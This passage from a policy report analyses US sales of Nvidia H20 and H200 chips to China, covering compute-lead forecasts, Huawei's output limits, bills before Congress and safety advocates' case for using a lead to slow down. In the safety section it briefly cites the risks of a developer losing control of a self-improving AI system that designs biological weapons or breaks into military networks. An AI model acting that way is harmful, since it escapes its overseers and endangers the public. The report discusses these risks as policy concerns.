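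This arrangement is on firmer legal ground than the 15 percent agreement for the H20, because it is formally neither a licence fee nor an export tax. In practice it is close to an export tax, since it applies essentially only to chips that are imported and then re-exported. The official justification was a Commerce Department finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs and relies too heavily on foreign suppliers. The duty does not reduce that reliance, because it exempts chips used in the United States.

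Some supporters of the sales also criticized the fee. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, makes the dependence argument and adds that the sales pay for American research. But it says the 25 percent fee undermines the policy, because the fee either raises the price of an H200, which makes Huawei's chips more competitive, or is absorbed by Nvidia, which then has less to spend on research.

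### Forecasts of the American lead

Before the January rule, the most detailed forecasts came from the Institute for Progress, which opposed the sales. It measured chips in B300-equivalents, the number of B300s with the same total TPP, and compared the new compute that each country's companies would acquire in 2026. It expected American chip designers to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents, with three-quarters going to American companies and the rest to partner countries. China would make 167,000. With no exports and no smuggling, the American lead would be

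(0.75 × 6.89 million) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

If China buys 26 percent of the 4.34 million that Nvidia was planning to make, the same as its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, the Chinese total rises by 1.13 million and the lead drops to 4.0. If Nvidia can't expand production to meet the extra demand, the Chinese orders reduce what everyone else gets and the lead drops to 3.3.

| Chips reaching China in 2026 | US companies' new compute as a multiple of China's |
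|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 |
| No exports, 4% of US chips smuggled | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| B30As equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| B30As equal to 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| All US chip companies sell to China | 1.6, down to a Chinese lead of 1.1 |

The row with smuggling is a better starting point than the 31-fold lead, which was unrealistic because smugglers were already getting chips into China. The ratios also cover only chips made in 2026. The Institute for Progress put the existing American lead in AI supercomputers at about fivefold, so one year of sales would change the lead in total stock much less than the lead shown in the table.

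For the H200, Khan and colleagues assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much as in the B30A cases but get only 70 percent as much compute for their money. They also assumed that Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies and that smugglers would bring in some Blackwells. The American lead would be 21-fold to 49-fold without exports or smuggling, and unrestricted H200 sales would cut it to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. The range is wide because of uncertainty about Chinese demand and about whether American developers would learn to exploit Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic.

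The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute that year than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Split evenly among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would let each company build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus. But at $40,000 each, the chips would cost $120 billion, and Huang put the whole Chinese data-centre market at $50 billion in 2025. Even at half that price they would cost $60 billion, so the scenario is best read as an upper limit.

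Market estimates closer to Nvidia's position imply smaller volumes. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought H200 sales to China could bring in about $10 billion a year if Beijing allowed them. At $40,000 per chip, that is 250,000 chips, just over a quarter of the later cap. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the decision's effect depended on whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million, and Trump's announcement was compatible with either.

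The January cap ruled out the most extreme cases. By the Institute for Progress's method, 900,000 H200s equal about 240,000 B300s in TPP. Adding them to China's total would reduce the American lead from 31-fold to about 13-fold, or from nearly 12-fold to between 7-fold and 8-fold if smuggling continued. IAPS and McGuire both estimated that sales up to the cap would add about 250 percent to the compute China could otherwise expect in 2026. The American lead would remain large despite this gain because China was starting from so little. An official could accept sales on this scale if the aim was to keep a several-fold lead, but would have reason to object if the concern was what Chinese developers can build.

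### Does Huawei already match Nvidia?

The officials' comparison of the two systems holds up. CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with a TPP of about 12,000, for a total of 4.6 million. Nvidia's NVL72 has 72 Blackwells, for a total of 2.6 million at the B200's rating. Even if a 910C delivers only 60 percent of an H100's performance in practice, the Huawei system still outperforms Nvidia's. It needs more than five times as many chips and about four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The extra power matters less in China, which has plenty of electricity.

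But a shortage of chips limits how many CloudMatrix systems Huawei can build, since each one needs 384. The Council on Foreign Relations made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would have 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei could then build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, plus about 600 of a larger successor, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks. Huawei's total computing power output would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. Huawei's published plans showed its 2026 chips with a lower TPP than the 910C.

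The official claim therefore depends on the forecast of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, at least ten times the government's own estimate of 200,000 for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reported that Huawei was planning to make 600,000.

Two shortages make the higher forecast hard to believe. Each 910C needs two processor dies, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* says that the vast majority came from TSMC, through a purchase that evaded American sanctions. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies that way, enough for 1.45 million chips at most, and had already used some. SMIC could make more, but according to estimates collected by the Institute for Progress, only 5 to 20 percent of its Ascend dies worked. Memory was even scarcer. The Institute for Progress calculated that China's 2026 production of high-bandwidth memory would be enough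 for only 275,000 910Cs, though Huawei also had Korean memory in stock.

How much the H200 sales would add to China's compute depends heavily on which forecast of Huawei's output is right. An H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than a 910C, so the cap of roughly 900,000 H200s is equivalent to about 1.2 million 910Cs.

| 910Cs made in 2026 | Equivalent in H200s | Added by 900,000 H200s |
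|---|---|---|
| 275,000 (limit set by Chinese memory) | 210,000 | 430% |
| 600,000 (Huawei's reported plan) | 450,000 | 200% |
| 3 million (officials' "few million") | 2.3 million | 40% |

Huang also rated China's chipmaking highly, saying it was "nanoseconds behind" the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Even if he and the officials were right, the H200 would add the equivalent of two-fifths of Huawei's output, and Huawei would still be far behind in quantity. Three million 910Cs have about 14 percent of the TPP that the Institute for Progress expected Nvidia alone to produce in 2026. To make even that many, Huawei would have needed several times more high-bandwidth memory than outside analysts could find in China.

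## The China hawks' objection and the bills in Congress

China hawks are the officials, legislators and analysts who treat China as the main US adversary and want to restrict its access to advanced technology. They opposed the H20 sales in 2025 and then the H200 sales. They accept the AI dominance doctrine and all four premises that put it in conflict with the sales, and they often quote Trump's own officials to make their case. By early December 2026 they were close to adding three bills to the annual defence bill, though none of the three would ban the H200.

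### From the July letters to the January hearing

Two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, former officials including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick asking him to stop the sales. They called the H20 a potent accelerator of Chinese AI and warned that the chips would help China's military, make it harder for American companies to get chips, and weaken export controls in general. Moolenaar and Senate Democrats, including Slotkin, also wrote to Lutnick that month.

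The H20 was a poor training chip, so its critics had to explain why inference mattered, but they no longer needed to do so with the H200. On January 14, 2026, the day before BIS published the H200 rule, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, held a hearing on "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party". In his speech, which the committee published as *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he affirmed each of the four premises: that AI directly affects the military balance, that Chinese developers desperately want Nvidia's chips, that China cannot make cutting-edge chips at scale, and that it "would likely overtake us" if Nvidia could sell there freely.

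Mast told a Republican policy group in February that it did not have to take his word for the stakes. According to The Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race, Mast Leads Effort*, he cited Bessent's remark that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, would be useless if Chinese AI could get around it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's prediction that AI would redefine military affairs within a decade. Mast reasoned that if those statements were true, the United States should treat its best chips like fighter jets and tanks, which it does not sell to China.

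Quoting the administration also helps Republicans who do not want to be seen opposing Trump. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana presented his bill as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy", according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), although the White House adviser on AI had opposed the House version.

### Why a lead in AI might compound

Mast also went beyond an ordinary arms-race argument by claiming that a lead in AI builds on itself. Because AI "works to improve other AI", he said, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead".

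In an ordinary arms race, a country that lets its rival acquire ten missiles can restore the balance by building ten more of its own. But if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement, the harm from a sale keeps growing after delivery. Take some invented numbers. American AI starts with a capability of 100 and Chinese AI with 80, and a shipment of American chips would raise China to 90. Three years later the position depends on how AI progresses:

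| How AI progresses | US | China without the chips | China with the chips | US lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gains 50 points a year | 250 | 230 | 240 | 10 |
| Each side grows 50% a year | 338 | 270 | 304 | 34 |
| Growth rate rises with capability (50% a year at 100, 40% at 80) | 607 | 327 | 448 | 121 |

With steady gains, the shipment still reduces the US lead by ten points after three years. With constant percentage growth, it reduces the lead by 34 points, although without the sale the United States would stay exactly 25 percent ahead throughout. The leader pulls away as Mast described only when growth speeds up with capability, and in that case the shipment reduces the lead by 121 points.

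Developers in such a race would need chips both to train each new model and to run the AI systems doing the research, so an inference chip such as the H20 would also help.

Compounding especially weakens the dependence argument, in which the United States lets China gain now in return for a later benefit. If an early gain grows twelvefold in three years, the later benefit has to be very large to make up for it.

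But a lead compounds only if the follower cannot easily copy the leader. Chinese developers can read published research and use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Mast himself counts distillation among China's methods of catching up. An official who believes in compounding could also argue that the United States can tolerate some sales. In the fastest case above, the American lead grows from 10 points to 159 even though China gets the chips. The harm from a sale depends heavily on how strongly AI improves AI, and Mast gave no estimate of that.

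### Military use

Mast's examples of military AI include command and control, intelligence, cyber operations and nuclear modernisation. He told the Ripon Society about swarms of attack drones in Ukraine that coordinate with one another, and about analysts who use AI to find targets and track an enemy's supplies. He also worried that China could calculate where American air defences have gaps.

Officials replied that the chips on sale were too old to matter much and that the January rule forbids military use of the H200. Huang told CNN in July 2025 that China's military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. The Chinese regulator's complaint about "backdoors" gives that argument some support. But chips already in China would keep working after a ban on future sales, and an army can also benefit from models that a civilian company trains.

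Knowing how much the Chinese military uses Nvidia chips would not end the dispute, because hawks differ over whom they want to keep the chips from. Mast told an industry audience in February that he wanted "no Chinese military end-users", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). Better screening of buyers would serve that aim. At the January hearing, however, he said that China buys chips to deprive an American company of them, to put a Chinese company ahead of an American one, or to strengthen its military. Screening does not address the first two. Mast conceded that "not every chip sale is a military sale", and someone who also objects to the civilian sales is trying to hold back China's whole AI industry.

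### China's shortage of chips

Most hawks see China's shortage of compute as the main American advantage. Mast said that if Chinese factories try to make 100 advanced chips, "they're lucky if they get 30 of them to work". The Institute for Progress's figures for Ascend processors are even lower.

Mast also said that the American lead grew after Trump began blocking the most advanced chipmaking tools in 2019. The lead could have grown for other reasons, such as heavy American investment. In April 2026, he and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, issued a joint statement after a classified briefing by the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Departments of State and Energy. They said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "have strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race" and that China is trying to catch up through smuggling, distillation and remote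 access.

The statement is modest evidence, because both chairmen already supported tighter controls and the conclusion is their own, since the intelligence agencies published nothing. It does suggest that the agencies had not told them the controls were failing.

The administration replied that Huawei had comparable chips and would soon make them in the millions. Huawei's shortages of processors and memory are evidence against that claim. Sacks made a better point when he said that China was refusing the H200, which a country desperate for compute would presumably buy. Mast explained the refusal by saying that Xi "hates how badly that they need our chips". A government that puts long-term independence first can turn away chips that its companies want, so the refusal does not prove that China has enough.

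Some hawks disagreed with Sacks only about how much to sell. The House committee on China would have accepted some sales under a cap on China's total compute, but BIS's January rule has no such cap.

### Chips that American companies also want

Each advanced chip that Nvidia makes for China might be one fewer for an American buyer. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it did not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones. Whether that holds for the H200 depends on what limits Nvidia's output. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reported on December 3 that high-bandwidth memory was in short supply and that production had struggled to keep up with demand for AI.

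If memory is the limit, the cost to American buyers is easy to estimate. Each H200 uses 141 gigabytes and each B200 uses 180, so the memory in the 900,000 H200s that China could buy under the January cap would be enough for

900,000 × 141 ÷ 180 ≈ 705,000 B200s.

Those B200s would have about 1.8 times the total TPP of the H200s, so American companies would lose more compute than China gained. But this applies only to newly made chips, because selling an H200 that is already in a warehouse takes no memory away from Blackwell production.

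The two sides are close in principle. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee in December that American buyers should have priority for the best chips and get a larger share than any other country. The two sides disagree about whether sales to China take anything from Americans, and whether Nvidia or the government should decide.

### Security controls as a bargaining tool

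Hawks also object to trading export controls for commercial terms, as Trump did when he linked H20 sales to magnets and then asked for a share of the revenue. A foreign government that wins one concession on chips has good reason to ask for another. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports the same worry a year later, when Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi as the two met in September.

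From July 2025, officials openly described the H20 sales as part of a trade bargain. People who think the magnet shortage endangered American factories and those who think the US should never bargain away a compute lead can agree on every fact and still disagree about the trade. Their dispute is largely about aims, except for the question of how often Beijing will try the same pressure again.

The two sides similarly disagree about dominance. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said at the December hearing that the race is "not simply about market share", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The hawks would give up the Chinese market to keep a lead in capability, but they do want market share elsewhere. In April 2026 Mast's committee approved a bill to promote exports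 of American AI systems and hardware around the world.

### The GAIN AI Act and American buyers

Banks wrote the GAIN AI Act to give American companies access to advanced chips before Nvidia and its competitors could sell them to China or other adversaries. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress passes this defence bill every year, so legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass alone.

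Negotiators removed the provision from the final bill. It had supporters in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the White House backed Nvidia's lobbying against it, and that Banks complained to Huang at the December hearing that the company had spent $5 million on the effort.

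Banks says that BIS incorporated the act's core principles into the January 2026 rule, and the rule's condition on American supply does resemble them. But under the rule, the company that profits from the sale certifies that the condition is met. The Senate version of Banks's next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would instead require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that exports will not undermine American supply. Officials would then have to defend a doubtful certification to the legislators who oversee them.

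### The AI OVERWATCH Act and congressional review

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House in December 2025. He modelled it on the law that lets Congress review proposed foreign military sales, such as missiles or fighter jets, before they go ahead. The House version sets two performance thresholds. Chips above the lower one would need a licence, and chips above the higher one could not go to China or other "countries of concern". For licensed chips, Congress would have 30 days to stop a sale by passing a joint resolution.

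A joint resolution needs the president's signature, so Trump could veto any attempt to block a licence that his administration wanted to grant. Congress would then need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override the veto. In 2019 Trump vetoed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. The review would therefore delay and publicise chip sales more often than it stopped them. BIS expected roughly two additional applications a week under the January rule, so Congress would probably examine only the largest.

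The outright ban on stronger chips matters more. BIS already refuses to license Blackwells for China, so the ban would change nothing at first. But Trump could reverse that policy without Congress, and in August 2025 he talked of selling China a weakened Blackwell. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the committee, said the House version would block Blackwell sales for at least two years. The Senate version would block them for 18 months, until about June 2028 if the bill became law in December 2026.

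Sacks opposed the House bill, sharing a post that said it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and adding the word "Correct". The description is fair, since a president cannot offer Beijing a chip that the law forbids him to sell, but the hawks see that restriction as the advantage of a statute. Mast answered that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell the H200, but that he himself advised against it. Other parts of the administration were more helpful, and Mast said the final committee text drew partly on the administration's technical advice.

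The committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present" and said that Congress "is not a good regulator". He feared that a review at the end of the licensing process would delay production, and suggested moving the review to the beginning.

The vote was lopsided partly because the bill did not ban the H200. Meeks had introduced a separate bill to ban it, but the committee had not taken it up. Republicans also voted down a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales endanger national security. Meeks supported Mast's bill anyway because it would delay the sales and let Congress examine them.

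### The Chip Security Act and location checks

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms on advanced chips sent abroad, to prevent diversion. Faisal describes these mechanisms as location tracking or inventory monitoring. Mast's committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of its sponsors, says the vote was unanimous.

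Location checks could work by timing signals, as BIS had suggested under the diffusion rule. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip responds to a secure server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. The check proves that the chip has not moved to China but does not show who is using it, so a Chinese company could still rent it in Malaysia.

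In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Moolenaar argues that the bill carries out the AI Action Plan because it brings in location checks and keeps compute from adversaries. He is right about location verification, which the plan recommended exploring, but the AI Action Plan does not state that an H200 sold under licence counts as compute to be denied to adversaries.

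Nvidia was the biggest opponent of both the bill and the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to a former congressional aide quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). The company had long maintained that nobody was smuggling its chips. By December it was deploying its own tracking software, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is impractical.

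Tracking creates a problem for anyone who wants Chinese developers to depend on American chips, because Beijing had already cited tracking features as a reason to distrust the H20. Most hawks would see little loss if the features deterred Chinese buyers.

### The MATCH Act and chipmaking tools

The proposed MATCH Act is meant to keep China from making the chips that Nvidia could not sell it. The Commerce and State Departments would identify the equipment that China cannot replace and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They would also press allies to match American controls on equipment sales and servicing, and allied governments would have 150 days to align their rules. The main companies affected would be ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

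Servicing matters because complex machines need regular repairs and parts. An early version of the bill would have banned servicing of restricted tools in China, but according to Faisal, negotiators softened this to allow it with American permission. ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, has the most at stake.

Mast's committee approved the bill on April 22. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips", he said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). He expected that to remain true for years. The committee also approved other enforcement measures that day, including more export-control officers abroad and payments to whistleblowers.

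Supporters of the chip sales have reason to back the MATCH Act too, because the dependence argument works only if Huawei cannot easily increase its output, and because the Action Plan had proposed similar measures. The disagreement over the bill is therefore mainly about how hard to push friendly governments. China's embassy objected to the whole group of bills for a different reason, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

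### Where the bills stood in December 2026

In July 2026 senators put the three surviving bills into a package of amendments to the defence bill for the next fiscal year. The bills gained support in November, after reports of a relationship between Huang and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Banks and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren called on Congress to pass them. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

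The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bills, saying they could make American companies less competitive. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) likewise urged Congress to protect the chip industry by leaving the bills out of the NDAA. The White House declined to comment on the bills in November, although it had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

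On December 3 Scott backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal says Scott's approval was the last one needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills.

| Bill | Main requirement | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Serve American buyers before Chinese ones | Dropped from the previous defence bill, partly reflected in the January 2026 rule |
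| AI OVERWATCH Act | No Blackwell-class sales to China for 18 months, and a 30-day congressional review of other advanced chips | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Allied controls on selling and servicing chipmaking tools | Agreed for the defence bill, not yet law |

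The AI OVERWATCH Act had also gained language against remote access by Chinese companies, an aim it shared with a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act.

Both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill, and Trump had to sign it. He would find it hard to stop the chip measures at that stage, since a veto would also hold up the rest of the bill. When he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over other matters, Congress overrode him. Even if the three bills become law, BIS can still license H200 sales to China.

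## The safety advocates' objection and their disagreements

Many of the people most worried about losing control of advanced AI also want to keep the best chips out of China. They often support the same restrictions as the hawks, who want the United States to get ahead and stay ahead. But the safety advocates want a lead large enough for American developers to slow down, test their systems and fix them before building stronger ones.

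Safety advocates and hawks would therefore disagree about a safety agreement. If China accepted inspections of its largest AI projects, an advocate might sell it H200s in return, while a hawk would still see a rival gaining compute. They would also disagree about who had won if an American company built the most powerful system and then lost control of it. Some of the dangers of AI don't depend on the developer's nationality. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warns, for example, that self-improving AI could design new biological weapons and break into well-defended military networks.

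### How a lead turns into time

The best-known supporter of this argument is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead. He described the limit of that buffer in September, writing that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

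Suppose an American developer is twelve months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and needs nine months to make its next system safe. It can do all the work and still finish first. If chip sales cut the lead to six months, the developer has to skip three months of the work or let the rival go first. But cutting a lead from 24 months to 18 would do no harm, because the developer would still have time for all nine months of work. How much a sale matters therefore depends on how long the safety work takes, which nobody knows.

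The compute ratios from the H200 debate can be turned into rough lengths of time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. A guess by Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, gives a similar answer. He thought that better methods were making training about four times cheaper each year, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could reach the leader's present position in

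log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

The table applies the range of one to two years per factor of ten to the Institute for Progress's forecasts. The row for licensed sales uses the January cap of about 900,000 H200s.

| Chips reaching China in 2026 | US lead in new compute | Equivalent lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31-fold | 18 to 36 months |
| No exports, smuggling continues | about 12-fold | 13 to 26 months |
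| H200 sales up to the cap, smuggling continues | about 7.5-fold | 10 to 21 months |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, worst case | 1.2-fold | 1 to 2 months |

On these assumptions, sales up to the cap shorten the US lead by two to five months. That loss is modest if safety work takes a few months but serious if it takes a year or more. By the same conversion, the existing fivefold US lead in AI supercomputers is equivalent to 8 to 17 months.

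The lead in models can be even shorter, because a follower can copy. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, but its leading developer is only a couple of months behind because Chinese spies have stolen an American model's weights. The people overseeing the American project then have to decide whether to slow down when they have almost no lead. Chip controls can't prevent such theft, but they can limit how many copies of a stolen model China can run.

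### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

The argument works only if the leader slows down when it can, and the historical record is mixed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before release, at a time when no competitor had released a comparable model. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, continued at full speed after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the original reason for the work was gone, but almost nobody followed him.

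On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must "pace the frontier". Berkowitz said that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, but that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. Sacks, who had left the government by then, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in their favour.

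That is a reasonable test of sincerity, but a single company would find it hard to pass. OpenAI's main competitors are Anthropic and Google, and its lead over them is probably much shorter than America's lead over China. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei proposed addressing this by putting companies in democracies under common legal rules. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a similar proposal by Anthropic for a conditional pause. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone safer, so laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and verify that the others had stopped. The Fudan analysis interprets this as requiring both the United States and China to join.

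Trump rejected a slowdown almost at once. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Trump's view that whoever wins with AI wins. He and his allies regarded the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the administration refused because of the race against China.

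An extra six months of lead would therefore have made Washington little more cautious in 2026. But it would have kept the option of caution open for a later government, or for this one after a serious accident. Amodei made roughly that case in June 2026, when he listed chip controls among the policies that keep options open and said that such policies were "not enough". This claim is more modest than saying that a lead makes AI safer, and it is easier to defend, because a country with no lead would find it much harder to slow down alone even if its leaders wanted to.

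### Why chips delivered now may matter most

If AI will soon do the research that produces better AI, a chip delivered in 2026 matters more than the same chip delivered in 2030. The country with more compute when that process starts can run more AI systems as researchers and let each one do more experiments. Chips delivered later may arrive too late to change which country leads.

Growth in the total supply of chips has a similar effect. Suppose a shipment in 2026 equals half the compute China already has, and China's total doubles every year. By 2030 that total would be sixteen times as large, and the same shipment would equal about 3 percent of it. The sale could therefore matter a great deal if the race is decided in 2027, but hardly at all if it is decided in the 2030s.

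Amodei's argument in his January 2025 essay depended on this kind of timing. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would certainly have the chips. If China also got millions, the world would have two AI powers, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China did not get them, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a while, and might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI.

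That essay makes essentially the hawks' case for the lead and says little about using the lead to slow down. It appeared just after DeepSeek had shaken investors with cheap, capable models, which many took as proof that controls had failed. Amodei replied that falling costs were normal and that companies spend the savings on smarter models. If methods become four times as efficient, each chip does the work of four, so denying a rival the chip matters more. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. He thought controls could never stop purchases on that scale but could stop purchases a hundred times larger. He also wanted the H20 banned, three months before the government required a licence for it.

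The cap in the January 2026 rule would allow China 18 times as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly had. That is fewer than the millions Amodei was worried about, particularly if several Chinese companies share them, but close enough to explain his alarm. *Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026) reports that at Davos that month he called selling the chips "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison shows how much he thinks is at stake, but chips, unlike nuclear weapons, can just as easily be used for civilian work such as running a shopping website. In the January 2026 essay, as quoted by Lockwood, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself.

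Forecasts moved in his direction during 2026. In its November update, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Its forecasters gave AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, an H200 licensed in late 2026 could reach a Chinese data centre just before the period that matters most, while the benefits of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia would come afterwards. The researcher Ege Erdil expected slower progress. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

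If superintelligence is not expected until around 2040, the argument for chip controls can become an argument against them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* says that policymakers have to weigh the advantage controls protect against the damage they do elsewhere, including to America's share of the world market. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that armies and economies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so AI might not change national power for a decade or more. Over that period, controls could speed up China's effort to make its own advanced chips and leave Washington with less influence than it started with.

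The delay in adoption weakens the hawks' argument more than the safety advocates'. An army needs years to retrain and re-equip, but an AI system can become dangerous in the laboratory that builds it. The safety risk therefore depends on when developers can build such a system, which could be long before most companies and governments have learned to use it well.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

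Anthropic has argued for chip controls more persistently than any other large AI developer, and it supported the diffusion rule. Its witness at a Senate hearing in December 2025, Chhabra (2025), called access to chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May 2026, described compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI and credited export controls with protecting the American lead.

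Export controls leave more chips for American buyers such as Anthropic, and they weaken the Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic by selling capable models at low prices. Huang told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation, and a year later he made the same charge about the call to slow down.

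Some of Anthropic's conduct has cost it money. Chhabra told the senators that since September 2025 the company had refused to serve any business majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever it was based, and that no other frontier developer did the same. When Amodei attacked the chip sales at Davos, he was also criticising Nvidia, a supplier that had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Neither fact proves that the company is disinterested, since a firm can give up some customers to weaken its competitors or to win goodwill in Washington.

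Huang had at least as direct an interest on the other side. The important claims, such as how many chips Huawei can make, can be checked without trusting either man. Groups that sell neither chips nor models also reached conclusions close to Anthropic's. In July 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter from security specialists who opposed the H20 sales, but it relied on the military and economic arguments that hawks use. Safety groups often argue this way in Washington, perhaps because more legislators worry about China than about losing control of AI. This makes it hard to tell how much support the argument about time has on its own.

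### The safety case against controls

Some people with the same fears about AI think chip controls make matters worse. They object mainly that controls lead Beijing to think it is in a race. Amodei's hope that the United States and its allies might take "a commanding and long-lasting lead" would sound like a threat to any Chinese official who read it. An official who believed it would want to spend more money on AI and chips and less time on testing. The lead is supposed to allow time for caution, but a frightened rival may use up that time by speeding up. Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's January 2026 essay, supports export controls but objects to the essay's adversarial framing and its acceptance of a race.

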